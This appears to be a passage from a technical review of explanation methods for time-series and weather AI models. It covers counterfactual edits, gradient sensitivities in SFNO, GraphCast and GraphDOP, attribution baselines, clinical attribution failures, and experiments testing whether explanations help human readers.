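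In *Navigating Time's Possibilities*, Zuin and Veloso (2026) search over future inputs instead. They study a Brazilian food factory where a loss of vacuum disrupts odour removal. For each input variable, they train models to predict quantiles of its next value, such as the level it has a 90 per cent chance of staying below. Each candidate in their evolutionary search is a list of quantiles, one for every variable at every step over the next 30 seconds. The quantile models turn this list into input paths, and a forecasting model uses those paths to predict the pressure. The search favours candidates that bring the pressure close to 5 pascals, resemble present conditions and avoid unlikely quantiles.

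The search found an acceptable scenario in 28 of 30 runs, so it works reliably on the forecaster, but this doesn't show that the factory would recover if staff followed the scenario. Staff may also be unable to set many of the inputs, so experts have to look through the final population for a scenario they can act on.

For a machine that will eventually fail, the output can be a survival curve, the probability that the machine is still running at each future time. Karazian, Papapetrou and colleagues (2026), in *SurvCF(t)*, train a network to predict the hazard hₛ, the chance of failure in interval s if the machine has lasted until then. The survival curve and the expected remaining life are

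S(t) = (1 − h₀)(1 − h₁) … (1 − hₜ₋₁), and life = Δt × Σ S(t)

where Δt is the length of an interval. With a constant hazard of 10 per cent and no time limit, the expected life is 10 intervals. An edit that lowers the hazard to 8 per cent raises it to 12.5.

The user chooses a target, such as a 20 per cent longer predicted life, and the sensor channels the algorithm may edit. Gradient search changes the latest window of readings in those channels. The algorithm then restores the edited channels one at a time, starting with the least changed, and keeps each restoration if the prediction still meets the target.

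For simulated jet engines on realistic flights, the method met targets of 5 and 10 per cent in 92 per cent of cases, but never met a target of 50 per cent. For real Scania trucks, the success rate fell from 38 per cent at the lowest target to 15 per cent at the highest. In one successful case, changing three of eight activity counters raised a truck's predicted life from 77 to 97 time steps. That edit was unusually simple, whereas the average edit changed between 84 and 94 per cent of the counters.

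Karazian and colleagues conclude that plausibility was above 0.77 throughout, but only 20 to 53 per cent of the edits passed their plausibility test on an older set of simulated engines. The test is also weak for time series because it uses only each editable channel's average over the window, so a channel that fluctuates widely scores the same as a steady one with the same average.

They present the edits as guidance for operators, but the edits change readings from driving the truck has already done. Using them as guidance assumes that driving differently from now on would extend the truck's life. The network may have learned only that trucks with readings like the edited ones tend to last longer, perhaps because they have easier routes.

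### Ruling out impossible sequences

In some processes, fixed rules determine which sequences are possible. Buliga and colleagues give the example of a letting agency whose software predicts whether a negotiation with a customer will succeed. A search might suggest that staff check an application by hand before the automatic check, which the agency's rules forbid. Temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order in time, can express the rule:

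(not manual check) until automatic check

The formula is true if an automatic check eventually happens and no manual check comes before it. Software can translate the formula into an automaton, here with three states: waiting, satisfied and violated. Each activity in the sequence either moves the automaton to another state or leaves it where it is.

Buliga and colleagues build the rule into both steps of an evolutionary search. Crossover keeps every activity that the rule mentions in its original position and fills the other positions from the two parents. Mutation replaces an activity only with one that leads the automaton to the same next state. Mutation therefore cannot introduce a manual check before the automatic check, but it can introduce any activity afterwards. They prove that if the original sequence obeys the rule, so does every sequence that these steps produce.

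An ordinary evolutionary search with compliance as only one of its aims obeyed the rules in 80 to 99 per cent of cases on average. Guaranteeing compliance reduces variety, however. In one set of loan applications, where the rules mentioned half of all activity types, a stricter version that never changes those activities produced counterfactuals with an average distance of 0.09 from the original, compared with 0.60 for the ordinary search. Their diversity score was 0.11, compared with 0.61. They stay close to the original partly because the algorithm can change so little. The rules cover only activities, not numerical readings, and a sequence can obey all of them and still be very unlikely.

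### Edits that nobody could carry out

An edit can be realistic but impossible for a person to make. Chukwu, Schouten and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Should be Human-Centered and Temporally Coherent in Interventions*, argue that most current methods ignore this problem. Patients can choose to walk more but not to change their electrocardiogram. Someone with diabetes can eat less carbohydrate at noon, which affects blood glucose for hours, but cannot choose separate glucose values for one, two and three o'clock. Chukwu and colleagues prefer to change one input, model its effect on the rest of the series, and then check the new prediction.

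They also distinguish explanations from recommendations. An explanation changes the inputs until the prediction changes, and the size of the edit is measured as a distance between the two series. A recommendation is an action, and its burden on the person may be quite different from that distance. Removing a single spike from a glucose curve is a small edit, but it could require a permanent change of diet.

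In one study, researchers tested whether counterfactuals keep their target class under small variations. They generated counterfactuals for 100 cases from each of four datasets, using four methods: Native Guide; TSEvo, an evolutionary method; CoMTE, which replaces whole variables with those of a real series; and AB-CF, which replaces influential segments. They then added random noise to the recorded and edited series. On ECG200, a heartbeat dataset, fewer than 40 per cent of the Native Guide and TSEvo edits kept their target class when the noise was 0.4 times as large as the series' own variation. More than 65 per cent of the recorded series kept their correct class even when the noise was three times stronger.

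Searching for the smallest edit causes some of the fragility because it leaves the edited series close to the classifier's decision boundary. Suppose a classifier uses one number, the original series is 2 units from the boundary and the edited series is 0.1 units beyond it. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.4 units almost never changes the original's class, but it returns the edited series to its original class 40 per cent of the time. In this example, at least half of the edits should survive however close they are to the boundary, so closeness alone does not explain a survival rate below 40 per cent. For Native Guide and TSEvo, noise also raised the classifier's confidence in one of the two classes, so the network may favour that class whenever a series is noisy.

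CoMTE's edits were more robust. But ECG200 has only one variable, so CoMTE replaces the entire heartbeat with a real one from the other class, which shows the reader little about what changed the classification. The noise test is also more relevant to faulty measurements than to advice, because a patient who follows a diet imperfectly does not add independent errors to every reading.

Some newer methods make edits easier to understand. *ConceptCF* (Jutte, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) uses evolutionary search to change properties such as the scale of a movement or the strength of a frequency band, so the edit can be described in a sentence. *Adaptive Group-Based Counterfactual Explanations for Time-Series Rehabilitation Data* (2026) argues that edits to single time steps or short stretches often lose their clinical meaning when there are many sensors, and calls for methods that respect groups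 of sensors and the limits set by medical knowledge.

Karazian and colleagues limit the search to editable channels, which addresses another part of the criticism, but all other channels keep their recorded values. If engine load is editable and temperature is not, the edited series can combine a light load with the temperature that a heavy load produced. Kinjo's rollout comes closer to what Chukwu and colleagues want because it carries a change in advertising through to later sales. But it leaves out any effect of one driver on another, such as competitors cutting their prices in response to the advertising.

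## Sensitivities of weather and climate models in practice

An analyst can change the starting state of an AI weather model and run the model forward to see how the forecast changes. Forecasters can then ask which features of today's atmosphere would have to differ for a coming storm to be weaker. The answers are harder to check than those for the Lorenz system, because the physical weather models used for comparison only approximate the atmosphere, and their adjoints often simplify the models further.

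### A storm over the Bay of Biscay

In February 2010, Cyclone Xynthia killed more than 50 people in Europe. Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues (2025), in *Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?*, studied it with SFNO, a neural network that predicts 73 weather variables six hours ahead. Their target was the average kinetic energy of the wind over the Bay of Biscay,

K = (1/2N) Σ (u² + v²)

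where u and v are the eastward and northward winds at each of N grid points. They ran SFNO for six steps and backpropagated K to the starting state 36 hours earlier. For comparison, they used sensitivities for the same storm from the adjoint of a physical model called COAMPS, which two of the team had published with other colleagues in 2014.

Both sets of maps highlighted the same filament of moist air near the Azores, about 40 km wide, inside a much larger band of moisture from the tropics. Moistening the filament, or drying the air beside it, strengthened the later winds. The maps for temperature and northward wind also had similar shapes. When the team lengthened the forecast from 24 to 48 hours, the sensitive areas for geopotential, which describes the height of pressure surfaces, moved west, the direction from which weather arrives in those latitudes.

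The team then used the sensitivities to choose small changes to the starting state and reran SFNO. The changes were at most about 1 °C and 1 metre per second, about as large as real errors in the starting state. The kinetic energy rose by up to 70 m²/s² in places and fell by a similar amount when the team reversed the changes. This near-symmetry suggests that the derivative still described SFNO well at 36 hours. The same changes had almost no effect when applied 20 degrees further west.

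Baño-Medina and colleagues call the comparison "purely qualitative", because the two models differed in their starting data, variables and resolution. SFNO's sensitivities were blurrier, with lower peaks. SFNO depended heavily on geopotential, which partly masked the influence of the other variables. Geopotential and temperature are closely related, so a network can get much the same information from either, and a gradient shows only which one it uses. SFNO also responded to the upper atmosphere in a way the team cannot explain physically.

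Backpropagation computes the same kind of derivative as an adjoint, so AI gradients rest on the same linear assumption. The researchers mistakenly regard AI gradients as free of this assumption, which is why they hope to extend the method beyond five days. They would need to repeat the rerun test for a longer forecast. CW3E's *Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?* (2025), a notice from the research centre that led the study, lists choosing where aircraft should take measurements before a storm as a practical use.

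### Which observations help a forecast

Most AI weather models start from a gridded reconstruction of the atmosphere. GraphDOP, a network from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, learns directly from satellite and ground readings, so its gradients show how much each reading affects a forecast. In *Using Data Assimilation Tools to Dissect GraphDOP*, Laloyaux, Alexe and colleagues (2025) used these gradients to study forecasts of air pressure in Ireland for 8 November 2022, when the remains of Hurricane Martin arrived. In the 24-hour forecast, the most influential water-vapour readings lay just west of Ireland, where the storm was at the time. In the 48- and 72-hour forecasts, they lay further west, around the low-pressure systems of those days.

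Laloyaux and colleagues conclude that GraphDOP uses humidity to track weather systems, but call this interpretation partly speculative. They had no physical adjoint for comparison, and a network could produce a westward shift without getting the details right.

They also calculated whether each reading made the forecast better or worse. Let x_b be the readings that the previous forecast predicted, x_a the actual readings, F the forecast model and r what later happened. The forecast error is e(x) = (F(x) − r)ᵀ C (F(x) − r), where C sets the weight of each quantity. The new readings change it by approximately

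e(x_a) − e(x_b) ≈ (x_a − x_b)ᵀ [ J_bᵀ C (F(x_b) − r) + J_aᵀ C (F(x_a) − r) ]

where J_b and J_a are the Jacobians of F at x_b and x_a. Each reading's impact is its own term in this product, and a negative value means that it reduced the error. Suppose someone expects the leaky tank to hold 10 litres, a gauge shows 11, and the level an hour later is 9.9. Without the gauge, the forecast would have been 9, with a squared error of 0.81. With it, the forecast is exactly right. The formula gives 1 × [0.9 × (−0.9) + 0.9 × 0] = −0.81, the correct reduction.

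In early 2023, most types of observation reduced GraphDOP's 12-hour forecast error. Pressure readings from remote places such as the oceans reduced it more than those from Europe and the United States, where stations are dense. Data from two channels of a microwave instrument increased the error. Both channels mix signals from the ground and the atmosphere, which GraphDOP may not separate well.

An accurate reading can still score badly. GraphDOP's forecasts for northern Canada are a few tenths of a degree too cold. Readings warmer than the forecast counteract this bias and tend to score well, while colder ones tend to score badly even if they are accurate. Withholding the two channels would be a more direct test, which Laloyaux and colleagues suggest but have not carried out.

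Perkan, Zaplotnik and Skok (2025), in *Forecast Error Diagnostics in Neural Weather Models*, compared gradients with an intervention. They repeatedly pulled one part of their network's forecast towards the actual weather and measured how much the rest improved. Correcting the tropics barely helped forecasts for the middle latitudes, but correcting the lowest layer of the atmosphere or the stratosphere helped considerably. Gradients of the forecast error mostly agreed with these results, but they also showed that errors between about 40 and 50 degrees north were sensitive to tropical humidity.

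Perkan and colleagues suggest that stronger influences from elsewhere made the tropical influence negligible. Also, a gradient measures only sensitivity, while the benefit of a correction also depends on how wrong the forecast was in that region. Perkan and colleagues averaged the gradients' absolute values, so effects that cancel in a forecast still add up on the map.

### GraphCast over six hours

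Weather services estimate the current state of the atmosphere by *data assimilation*, which combines a recent forecast with new observations. One common version uses an adjoint to work out how the starting state should change to fit the observations. *Exploring the Use of Machine Learning Weather Models in Data Assimilation* (Tian, Holdaway and Kleist, 2024) tested whether AI models could supply the derivatives this requires. It compared GraphCast and NeuralGCM with the physical model MPAS-A. NeuralGCM combines a conventional solver for air movement with neural networks for processes such as cloud formation.

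They first confirmed that GraphCast's derivatives were correct. The tangent-linear model matched the effect of small finite changes to the input, and it agreed with the adjoint to 15 digits. They then changed the wind at one point in the jet stream, about 10 km up, and followed the effect for six hours. A wave spread downstream in both GraphCast and MPAS-A, but the two waves differed in size and, in the jet core, had opposite signs. GraphCast also kept a strong response at the original point, although the jet should have carried the disturbance away.

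The adjoint test measured how the temperature at that point depended on conditions six hours earlier. In MPAS-A, it depended on temperatures upstream, whereas in GraphCast the only earlier temperature that mattered was the one at the same point. The wind sensitivities were similar in the two models, apart from some noise and another strong sensitivity at the target point. GraphCast's sensitivities to humidity were about ten times as large as MPAS-A's. NeuralGCM's sensitivities had plausible upstream patterns but also noise at several heights, which Tian and colleagues attribute to the model's neural components.

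### Why the studies disagree

| | Xynthia study | Jet-stream study |
|---|---|---|
| Network | SFNO | GraphCast and NeuralGCM |
| Forecast | 36 hours | 6 hours |
| Target of the adjoint | Wind energy averaged over a region | Temperature at one point |
| Physical adjoint | Includes cloud and rain processes | Leaves out processes such as convection |

The different targets probably explain part of the disagreement. The Bay of Biscay box contains about 500 of SFNO's grid points, and averaging over them cancels much of the noise that a single point would show. GraphCast also predicts the change over six hours and adds it to the current state, so a disturbance stays in place unless the network has learned to subtract it. Training hardly prepares the network for an off-manifold input such as an isolated gust at one grid point. This may explain why the response persists at the original point. The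 fault still matters for data assimilation, which has to work with individual observations.

The humidity result is the least certain, because moisture affects temperature largely through condensation and convection, and the MPAS-A adjoint leaves convection out. Some of the tenfold gap may therefore come from this omission. But GraphCast's sensitivities were even larger at other heights, mainly above the jet stream, where the air contains very little water. Humidity can hardly change there, so a large sensitivity per unit of humidity may have little practical effect.

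Another explanation is how the models were trained. In slides for an ECMWF workshop, Penny argues that models such as GraphCast have a "dead" Jacobian because they learn to predict the average outcome, and so suppress the small disturbances that would grow in a chaotic atmosphere. SFNO's blurred sensitivities and low peaks fit this account, but GraphCast's excessive response to humidity does not. Neither study calculated a score for agreement, and the two differ in too many ways to isolate one cause. Running GraphCast on Xynthia and SFNO on the jet-stream test, with the same physical adjoint, would help separate the network's effect from the target's.

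### Correcting the starting state

Gradients can also improve a past forecast. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025), P. Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim adjusted GraphCast's starting state step by step to bring its forecast closer to what later happened. They used ERA5, a reconstruction that combines past observations with model forecasts, as the true weather. Across 732 starting times, the adjustments cut the ten-day error by 86 per cent on average, and the forecasts kept some skill for about 30 days. The method requires data on the later weather, so it can't improve a live forecast, but it might reveal errors in the estimated starting state.

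A follow-up test cast doubt on this. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted starting states to another network, Pangu-Weather, the average improvement peaked at only 21 per cent, on day 4. The adjustments may partly have compensated for GraphCast's errors. The leaky tank shows how. Suppose the model starts with 10 litres and predicts 3.49 litres at hour 10, but the real level is 3.84. The starting level may have been 11 litres, or the fraction retained each hour may be 0.9086 rather than 0.9. Both explanations give the same final level. Measuring the level at hour 1 would distinguish them, because it would be 9.9 litres in the first case and 9.09 in the second. But an adjustment to GraphCast has 10.8 million free values with which to fit a whole trajectory, so checking intermediate times may not settle the question there.

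In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) tried to separate the two kinds of error using low-rank adaptation, which leaves a network's weights fixed and adds a small trainable correction. For an m-by-n weight matrix, the correction is the product of an m-by-r matrix and an r-by-n matrix. With r = 2, it has 2(m + n) adjustable numbers instead of mn.

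Over 36 starting dates, adjusting only the starting state reduced GraphCast's ten-day loss by 79 per cent, adjusting only the weights by 76 per cent, and adjusting both by 80 per cent. Shifting the balance between the two corrections hardly changed the result. A good fit to later weather therefore cannot show whether the error was in the starting state or the weights.

They then used Pangu-Weather to check proposed changes to the starting state. If a change improved both models' forecasts, they kept it. If it improved only GraphCast's, they rejected it and adjusted GraphCast's weights instead. Without this check, the new starting states reduced errors by 79 per cent in GraphCast and 14 per cent in Pangu-Weather. With it, the reductions were 31 and 21 per cent. Adding the weight corrections raised GraphCast's reduction to 75 per cent.

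Changes that help both models are more likely to be real corrections to the estimated state of the atmosphere. But the study measured success by the same Pangu-Weather error it had used to decide which changes to accept, so this selection explains some of the better agreement. The two models may also share errors, including any in ERA5. Vonich and Hakim call for checks against independent observations and further models. The weight corrections also cannot be read as GraphCast's errors, because they made day-5 forecasts 9 per cent worse when used without the matching starting states.

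The 30-day result is also doubtful as a description of the atmosphere. *Can AI-based weather prediction models simulate the butterfly effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2026) found that none of the AI models tested reproduced the rapid growth of tiny errors in a physically consistent way, and some showed no sign of a fundamental limit to prediction. In a model where small errors grow too slowly, the starting state can influence the forecast for longer than it could in reality. Vonich and Hakim now question whether their 30-day forecasts showed that the atmosphere is predictable for longer or resulted from overfitting. Hakim remains optimistic about the wider approach, and *Using Adjoints of AI-based Weather Models to Study Predictability and Extreme Events* (Hakim, 2026) argues that the next phase of the AI revolution in weather prediction will involve the adjoints of these models.

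### El Niño without an adjoint

El Niño is a warming of the tropical Pacific that recurs every few years. Chen and colleagues examined CTEFNet, a network that takes 12 months of nine ocean and atmosphere variables and predicts an index of Pacific temperature for the next 24 months. They computed the predicted index's sensitivity to earlier sea temperatures and winds for 11 El Niño events between 1980 and 2021. In their convection study they had an exact adjoint to check such sensitivities against, but they had none for the real ocean and atmosphere, so they relied on three indirect checks.

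- *Consistency across events.* They kept only map points where the average sensitivity differed significantly from zero, and the pattern survived when they left out each of the strongest events in turn.
- *Finite changes.* They altered the inputs in three ocean regions, and CTEFNet's predictions changed by about as much as the gradients implied.
- *Known physics.* From about nine months ahead, a warmer eastern Pacific and stronger westerly winds raised the predicted index, as did a cooler tropical North Atlantic. Climate scientists had already proposed mechanisms for all of these.

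The finite changes confirm that the gradients capture how CTEFNet responds to its inputs, but not that the real ocean responds the same way. In the convection study, every network passed the same kind of check, including those whose sensitivities were badly wrong. Consistency across events makes a chance pattern less likely, but a network can make the same mistake every time. Only the comparison with known physics bears directly on the real climate, and it is easy to pass if researchers can choose among many proposed mechanisms after seeing the map. CTEFNet also learned from simulations by 18 climate models, so it may have inherited their shared errors. Chen and colleagues accept that their evidence shows consistency with established dynamics and is not direct validation.

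A stricter test would be to state in advance where the sensitivities should be strong, weak or reversed. Chen and colleagues' maps for La Niña, the corresponding cooling, were broadly reversed, which is encouraging. But a network that responded almost linearly to its inputs would have nearly the same gradient in both cases, so the reversal still has to be explained.

### Three baselines, three explanations

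Attribution also requires choosing a baseline. Higgs and colleagues list this choice among the difficulties that can distort the size or direction of an explanation when a model predicts a quantity rather than a class. In a 2023 study, Antonios Mamalakis and colleagues trained a network to estimate global warming from single-year temperature maps and found that the attributions changed substantially with the baseline.

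Suppose a model calculates the global temperature as 0.1 times the polar average plus 0.9 times the average elsewhere. If these averages are −12 °C and 17 °C one year, the result is 14.1 °C.

| Baseline (polar, elsewhere) | Difference to explain | Polar share | Share from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 °C everywhere | +14.1 | −1.2 | +15.3 |
| Pre-industrial (−16, 16) | +1.3 | +0.4 | +0.9 |
| Recent average (−11, 16.8) | +0.08 | −0.10 | +0.18 |

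With the zero baseline, the attributions show the poles cooling the planet. With the pre-industrial baseline, the poles account for almost a third of the warming, although they cover only a tenth of the area. With the baseline of recent years, they held the temperature down. The model and the year are the same in all three cases. Because the model is linear, integrated gradients and Shapley values would both give these figures. Someone studying long-term warming needs the pre-industrial baseline, while someone asking why this year was unusual needs the recent one. An attribution map shown without its baseline could support any of the three explanations.

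### Understanding the components instead

Disagreements between explanation methods are common in practice. *Moving beyond post hoc explainable artificial intelligence* (O'Loughlin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which 84 per cent of the practitioners interviewed had met such disagreements in their daily work. In 86 per cent of responses to a related online study, practitioners either resolved the disagreements by an arbitrary rule or did not know what to do.

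O'Loughlin and colleagues distinguish three kinds of understanding. *Instrumental* understanding means knowing how well a model performs. *Statistical* understanding means knowing how its outputs relate to its inputs, which is what post-hoc methods provide. *Component-level* understanding means knowing which part of the model causes a success or failure. They argue that climate scientists trust physical models largely because component-level understanding of these models is often achievable.

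In a 1995 case, several climate models implied the wrong direction for heat transport by the southern oceans. Researchers suspected the simulated clouds, and when they replaced the clouds' effect on radiation with observed values, the direction was correct. More recently, a climate model called CESM2 became unstable when scientists simulated the last ice age. They restored an older cloud component, which fixed the problem and helped them find incorrect particle concentrations in the new one. An input map could have shown that something was wrong, but probably not which part to repair.

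Neural networks can have understandable components too. O’Loughlin and colleagues describe three networks that imitate atmospheric convection. One had layers that enforce the conservation of energy and water, one had only a training penalty for violating conservation, and one had neither. The unconstrained network was the most accurate in a familiar climate, but the other two were more accurate in a climate 4 °C warmer. The advantage of the conservation layers is that researchers know exactly what guarantees conservation. The experiment doesn't show that such layers are necessary for good predictions, since the penalty also worked.

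They also concede that the parts of a climate model interact, so understanding each part does not fully explain the whole model's behaviour. Higgs and colleagues similarly defend post-hoc methods by arguing that complex physical weather models are arguably hard to interpret too. They add that analysts can apply post-hoc tests quickly and systematically to each newly published model, which matters because models in this field change so fast.

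SFNO illustrates the case for both understanding a model's components and computing its gradients. O'Loughlin and colleagues present its spherical version of the Fourier transform, which suits data on a globe, as an example of an understandable component. Baño-Medina and colleagues used gradients to find that SFNO is strangely sensitive to the upper atmosphere. Knowing about the transform would not have revealed this sensitivity, but the gradients did not show which part of the network was responsible for it.

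Some researchers now look for interpretable components in networks that weren't designed to be interpretable. *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model* (2026) uses a second network to re-express GraphCast's internal activity as a list of features, only a few of which are active at once. It relates one feature in layer 8 to the position, intensity and pressure structure of tropical cyclones. This relation shows that the information is present, but not that GraphCast uses it. To test whether it does, researchers would have to change the feature, continue the forecast, and see whether the predicted cyclone changes.

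## Clinical case studies and experiments with human readers

An explanation can describe a model correctly and still be useless to its reader. Much of the work on temporal explanations is intended for doctors, because intensive-care monitors and survival models make predictions from long patient records.

### Fourteen methods and two patients

Yadav and Subbian (2025), in *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications*, studied a network that predicts circulatory failure, which they define as raised blood lactate together with either low blood pressure or drugs to support the circulation. Every five minutes, the network estimates the risk of failure in the next 12 hours from 231 measurements and treatments, so a seven-day stay contains 2,016 time steps and 465,696 values. Its design prevents any prediction from using later readings. The network has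 only 28,600 parameters, but its area under the precision-recall curve was 0.68, against 0.35 for a Transformer almost 60 times larger.

One case study applied 14 methods to two patients with complete seven-day records and more than one episode of failure. For most methods, it compared the attribution maps for two consecutive predictions, five minutes apart. The maps differed greatly, although a patient's condition should hardly change in that time. Gradient and SHAP methods assigned most of the importance to the current time step and almost none to earlier hours. Methods that replace readings, such as occlusion, assigned importance to readings taken after the prediction. FIT's scores jumped abruptly from one step to the next.

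Yadav and Subbian recommend learned masks. The scores from Dynamask and Extrmask changed smoothly and rose before or near the start of an episode.

Changing a later reading cannot affect an earlier prediction in this network, so the later reading's score for that prediction should be zero. The nonzero scores must come from an error in how the scores were calculated or assigned to predictions. A developer could catch the error by changing a later reading and checking that the earlier prediction stays the same.

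The blank early hours are harder to judge. As in the leaky tank example, the older readings may have little direct effect if the current blood pressure and lactate already reflect what happened earlier. Replacing all readings older than an hour and rerunning the network would show whether the network uses them.

Two problems also weaken the evidence for masks. Dynamask's maps are smooth partly because its objective rewards smoothness. Yadav and Subbian computed each mask for the whole stay, while each gradient map explained a single prediction. A reading with a high mask score an hour before an episode may therefore have mattered only for the prediction made at that hour.

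Two patients show that a problem can occur, but not how common it is among the 5,069 stays in the test set. Yadav and Subbian call the failures "systemic", but they judged the maps by eye. They describe both patients as already in circulatory failure at the chosen steps. The prediction task excludes such steps, so these predictions may not be typical either. They intend the maps for developers checking a model and leave tests with clinicians to later work.

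### Explaining predicted survival

A dynamic survival model updates a patient's predicted survival curve as new measurements arrive. *DynSHAP* (Anokhina, Jürß and Liò, 2026) divides the patient's history into time bins and treats each pair of a bin and a feature as a player in the Shapley calculation, so bilirubin in the second bin and bilirubin in the third are different players. It computes a separate set of Shapley values for each future time on the curve.

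The basic versions of DynSHAP fill in missing values from other patients' records, which gives interventional Shapley values. Temporal DynSHAP draws each missing value from a linear model of the previous bin:

x_f(t) = w · x(t−1) + b + noise

Here x_f(t) is feature f in bin t, and x(t−1) contains all the features in the previous bin. The model works only forward in time, so a known later value does not affect how the method fills in an earlier one. In the earlier example of a single warm room, Temporal DynSHAP gives the same credits as causal Shapley values. Causal Shapley values change if the example is instead two separate rooms heated by the sun, but Temporal DynSHAP's credits would stay the same because it in effect assumes that each bin causes the next.

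Anokhina and colleagues tested the methods on 2,000 simulated patients with four features: a slowly varying biomarker, a treatment that starts partway through, a fixed risk factor and pure noise. They calculated reference Shapley values by drawing missing values from the true distributions. The table shows the root-mean-square error for two survival networks.

| Method | DySurv | Dynamic-DeepHit |
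|---|---|---|
| Temporal DynSHAP | 0.0032 | 0.0273 |
| Kernel DynSHAP (basic version) | 0.0064 | 0.0135 |
| Random noise | 0.0077 | 0.0265 |

The temporal version halved the error for DySurv but doubled it for Dynamic-DeepHit, where it did no better than random noise on this measure. Anokhina and colleagues suggest that Dynamic-DeepHit may not have learned the linear relationships in the data. The poor result for Dynamic-DeepHit is more surprising because the reference values also account for dependence over time, which should favour the temporal version.

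They also explained both networks on records of 312 patients with primary biliary cirrhosis, a liver disease. Both versions of DynSHAP highlighted bilirubin and albumin, in line with the medical literature. For Dynamic-DeepHit, the basic version assigned all the importance to the last bin, while the temporal version assigned more to earlier ones. Both results can be right. A strong direct effect of the last measurement is plausible because Dynamic-DeepHit passes it straight to its final layers, and the temporal version also credits early bilirubin for helping to predict later bilirubin.

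But in a deletion test on a second dataset, simulated from the records of people at risk of multiple sclerosis, removing the inputs that either version ranked highest changed DySurv's predictions no more than removing random inputs did.

Nguyen and Guilloux (2026), in *DynSurvX*, reduce the computation by selecting features before locating their effects in time.

1. Treat each feature's whole history as one player, compute the Shapley values, and keep the time-varying features whose share of the total exceeds a threshold.
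2. Divide each remaining feature's history into windows, as the dynamic version of WindowSHAP does, but with a threshold that adapts during the search.

This took 41 to 80 per cent less computation than WindowSHAP. However, opposite effects can cancel, as in TimeSHAP's pruning, so step 1 may discard a feature that matters at particular times. Nguyen and Guilloux acknowledge that this step can miss local effects, but changing its threshold made little difference on the liver data.

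In Nguyen and Guilloux's simulation, a patient dies when a hidden risk crosses a threshold, and only two of the five time-varying features affect that risk. DynSurvX's importance scores came closest to the theoretical ones when it explained CoxSig, which also predicted survival best. It put more weight on recent readings when explaining Dynamic-DeepHit and spread importance more widely when explaining DySurv. Nguyen and Guilloux accept that a mismatch could come from either the model or the explanation. Their theoretical scores are also not quite the same quantity as a Shapley value.

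The three models were about equally accurate on records of breast cancer patients, but CoxSig relied on early and recent measurements, Dynamic-DeepHit mainly on recent ones, and DySurv on all periods about equally. If a doctor learns from one of these maps that recent tumour markers matter most, that may therefore be true only of the model and not of the disease.

To judge whether their explanations made clinical sense, both teams compared them with published medical knowledge. Anokhina and colleagues left a comparison with clinicians' judgement to later work.

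### Can readers predict the model?

Researchers can test understanding more directly by asking people to predict a model's output from an explanation, a task called forward simulation. *XForecast* (Aksu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used this task to test written explanations of forecasts, with GPT-4 in place of human readers. A language model received a series and its forecast and wrote a short explanation. GPT-4 then tried to reproduce the forecast with and without that explanation. In a second version, GPT-4 generated a new series to fit the explanation and predicted how the forecasting model would continue it. Aksu and colleagues counted an explanation as useful if it brought GPT-4's prediction closer to the forecasting model's output.

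The study checked these metrics on 20 series for which both versions of the test agreed. People drew a forecast for each series before and after reading the explanation. Explanations that scored as useful on the metrics improved people's forecasts by 5 per cent, and the others made them 11 per cent worse. The metrics agreed moderately with the changes in people's forecasts (kappa 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). In a separate task, people saw the model's forecast and judged whether the explanation was useful. The kappa between their judgements and the metrics was 0.58.

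Participants were always predicting the model's forecast, so these results don't show that they predicted the real future better. An explanation can also help just by describing the forecast. In one published example, the explanation described the forecast as fairly flat after a sharp decline, and a reader could draw the line from that without knowing why the model predicts it.

Some of GPT-4's improvement didn't depend on which forecast was explained. For one forecaster on tourism data, GPT-4's error was 0.455 without an explanation, 0.341 with an explanation of a random forecast, and 0.291 with an explanation of the real one. About 70 per cent of the improvement therefore required no information about the real forecast, probably because the text also described the trends and cycles in the series. Aksu and colleagues didn't include random explanations in the human study, so some of the 5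 per cent may also be unrelated to the forecast being explained.

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) controlled how accurate the explanations were. They showed 200 online participants irregular curves of 200 points, each with an added peak or valley 30 points wide. A simulated AI labelled each curve by which of the two it contained. A heat map marked the pattern's location but not its kind, and the curves had other bumps of similar size. For three of the four groups, the researchers shifted the marked region so that it only partly overlapped the pattern. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted the labels of 20 more.

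| Overlap with the true pattern | Average correct predictions | Participants who could describe the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy. The drop in accuracy between 100 and 85 per cent overlap was too uncertain to interpret, but accuracy was clearly lower at 70 and 55 per cent overlap than at 100. Many benchmarks of attribution methods also measure overlap with a planted answer. A small difference between two methods on such a benchmark may therefore make no difference to readers, although the experiment doesn't show whether this is true for differences of 15 points or less.

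Even among the 51 participants shown perfect maps, only 23 predicted at least 80 per cent of the labels correctly, while many others stayed near chance. Of the 23, only 12 could say what rule the AI used. Some participants described the highlighted areas but never mentioned the curve underneath, so they may not have understood how to read a heat map.

People's sense of understanding was a poor guide to how well they could make predictions. With perfect maps, 59 per cent agreed that they understood how the AI worked. When the overlap was 70 per cent, 40 per cent still agreed, and when it was 55 per cent, 37 per cent did, although their predictions were barely better than guesses. Every group had a heat map, so the experiment can't show whether the inaccurate maps misled people or just didn't help them.

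*INSIGHTS* (Eini Porat, Gutman and colleagues, 2026) explains a model through a small set of examples instead of scores. Its algorithm looks for stretches of data with notable events, such as a sudden change or a value outside the normal range, and favours examples that differ from those already chosen. In an experiment, 103 people, recruited mainly from science and engineering programmes, saw six examples of a model predicting share prices. The model repeated the previous price with some noise. Participants then answered four questions, each time trying to recognise the model's predictions among three options.

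People who saw the INSIGHTS examples were right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent of the time for people who saw examples chosen by an older method, ProtoDash. Guessing would give 33 per cent, so people seem to have learned something from both sets of examples. The difference between the two methods could be due to chance (p = 0.08), so it only weakly supports the claim that INSIGHTS improves understanding. Recognising such a simple model is also much easier than predicting what a patient monitor will do.

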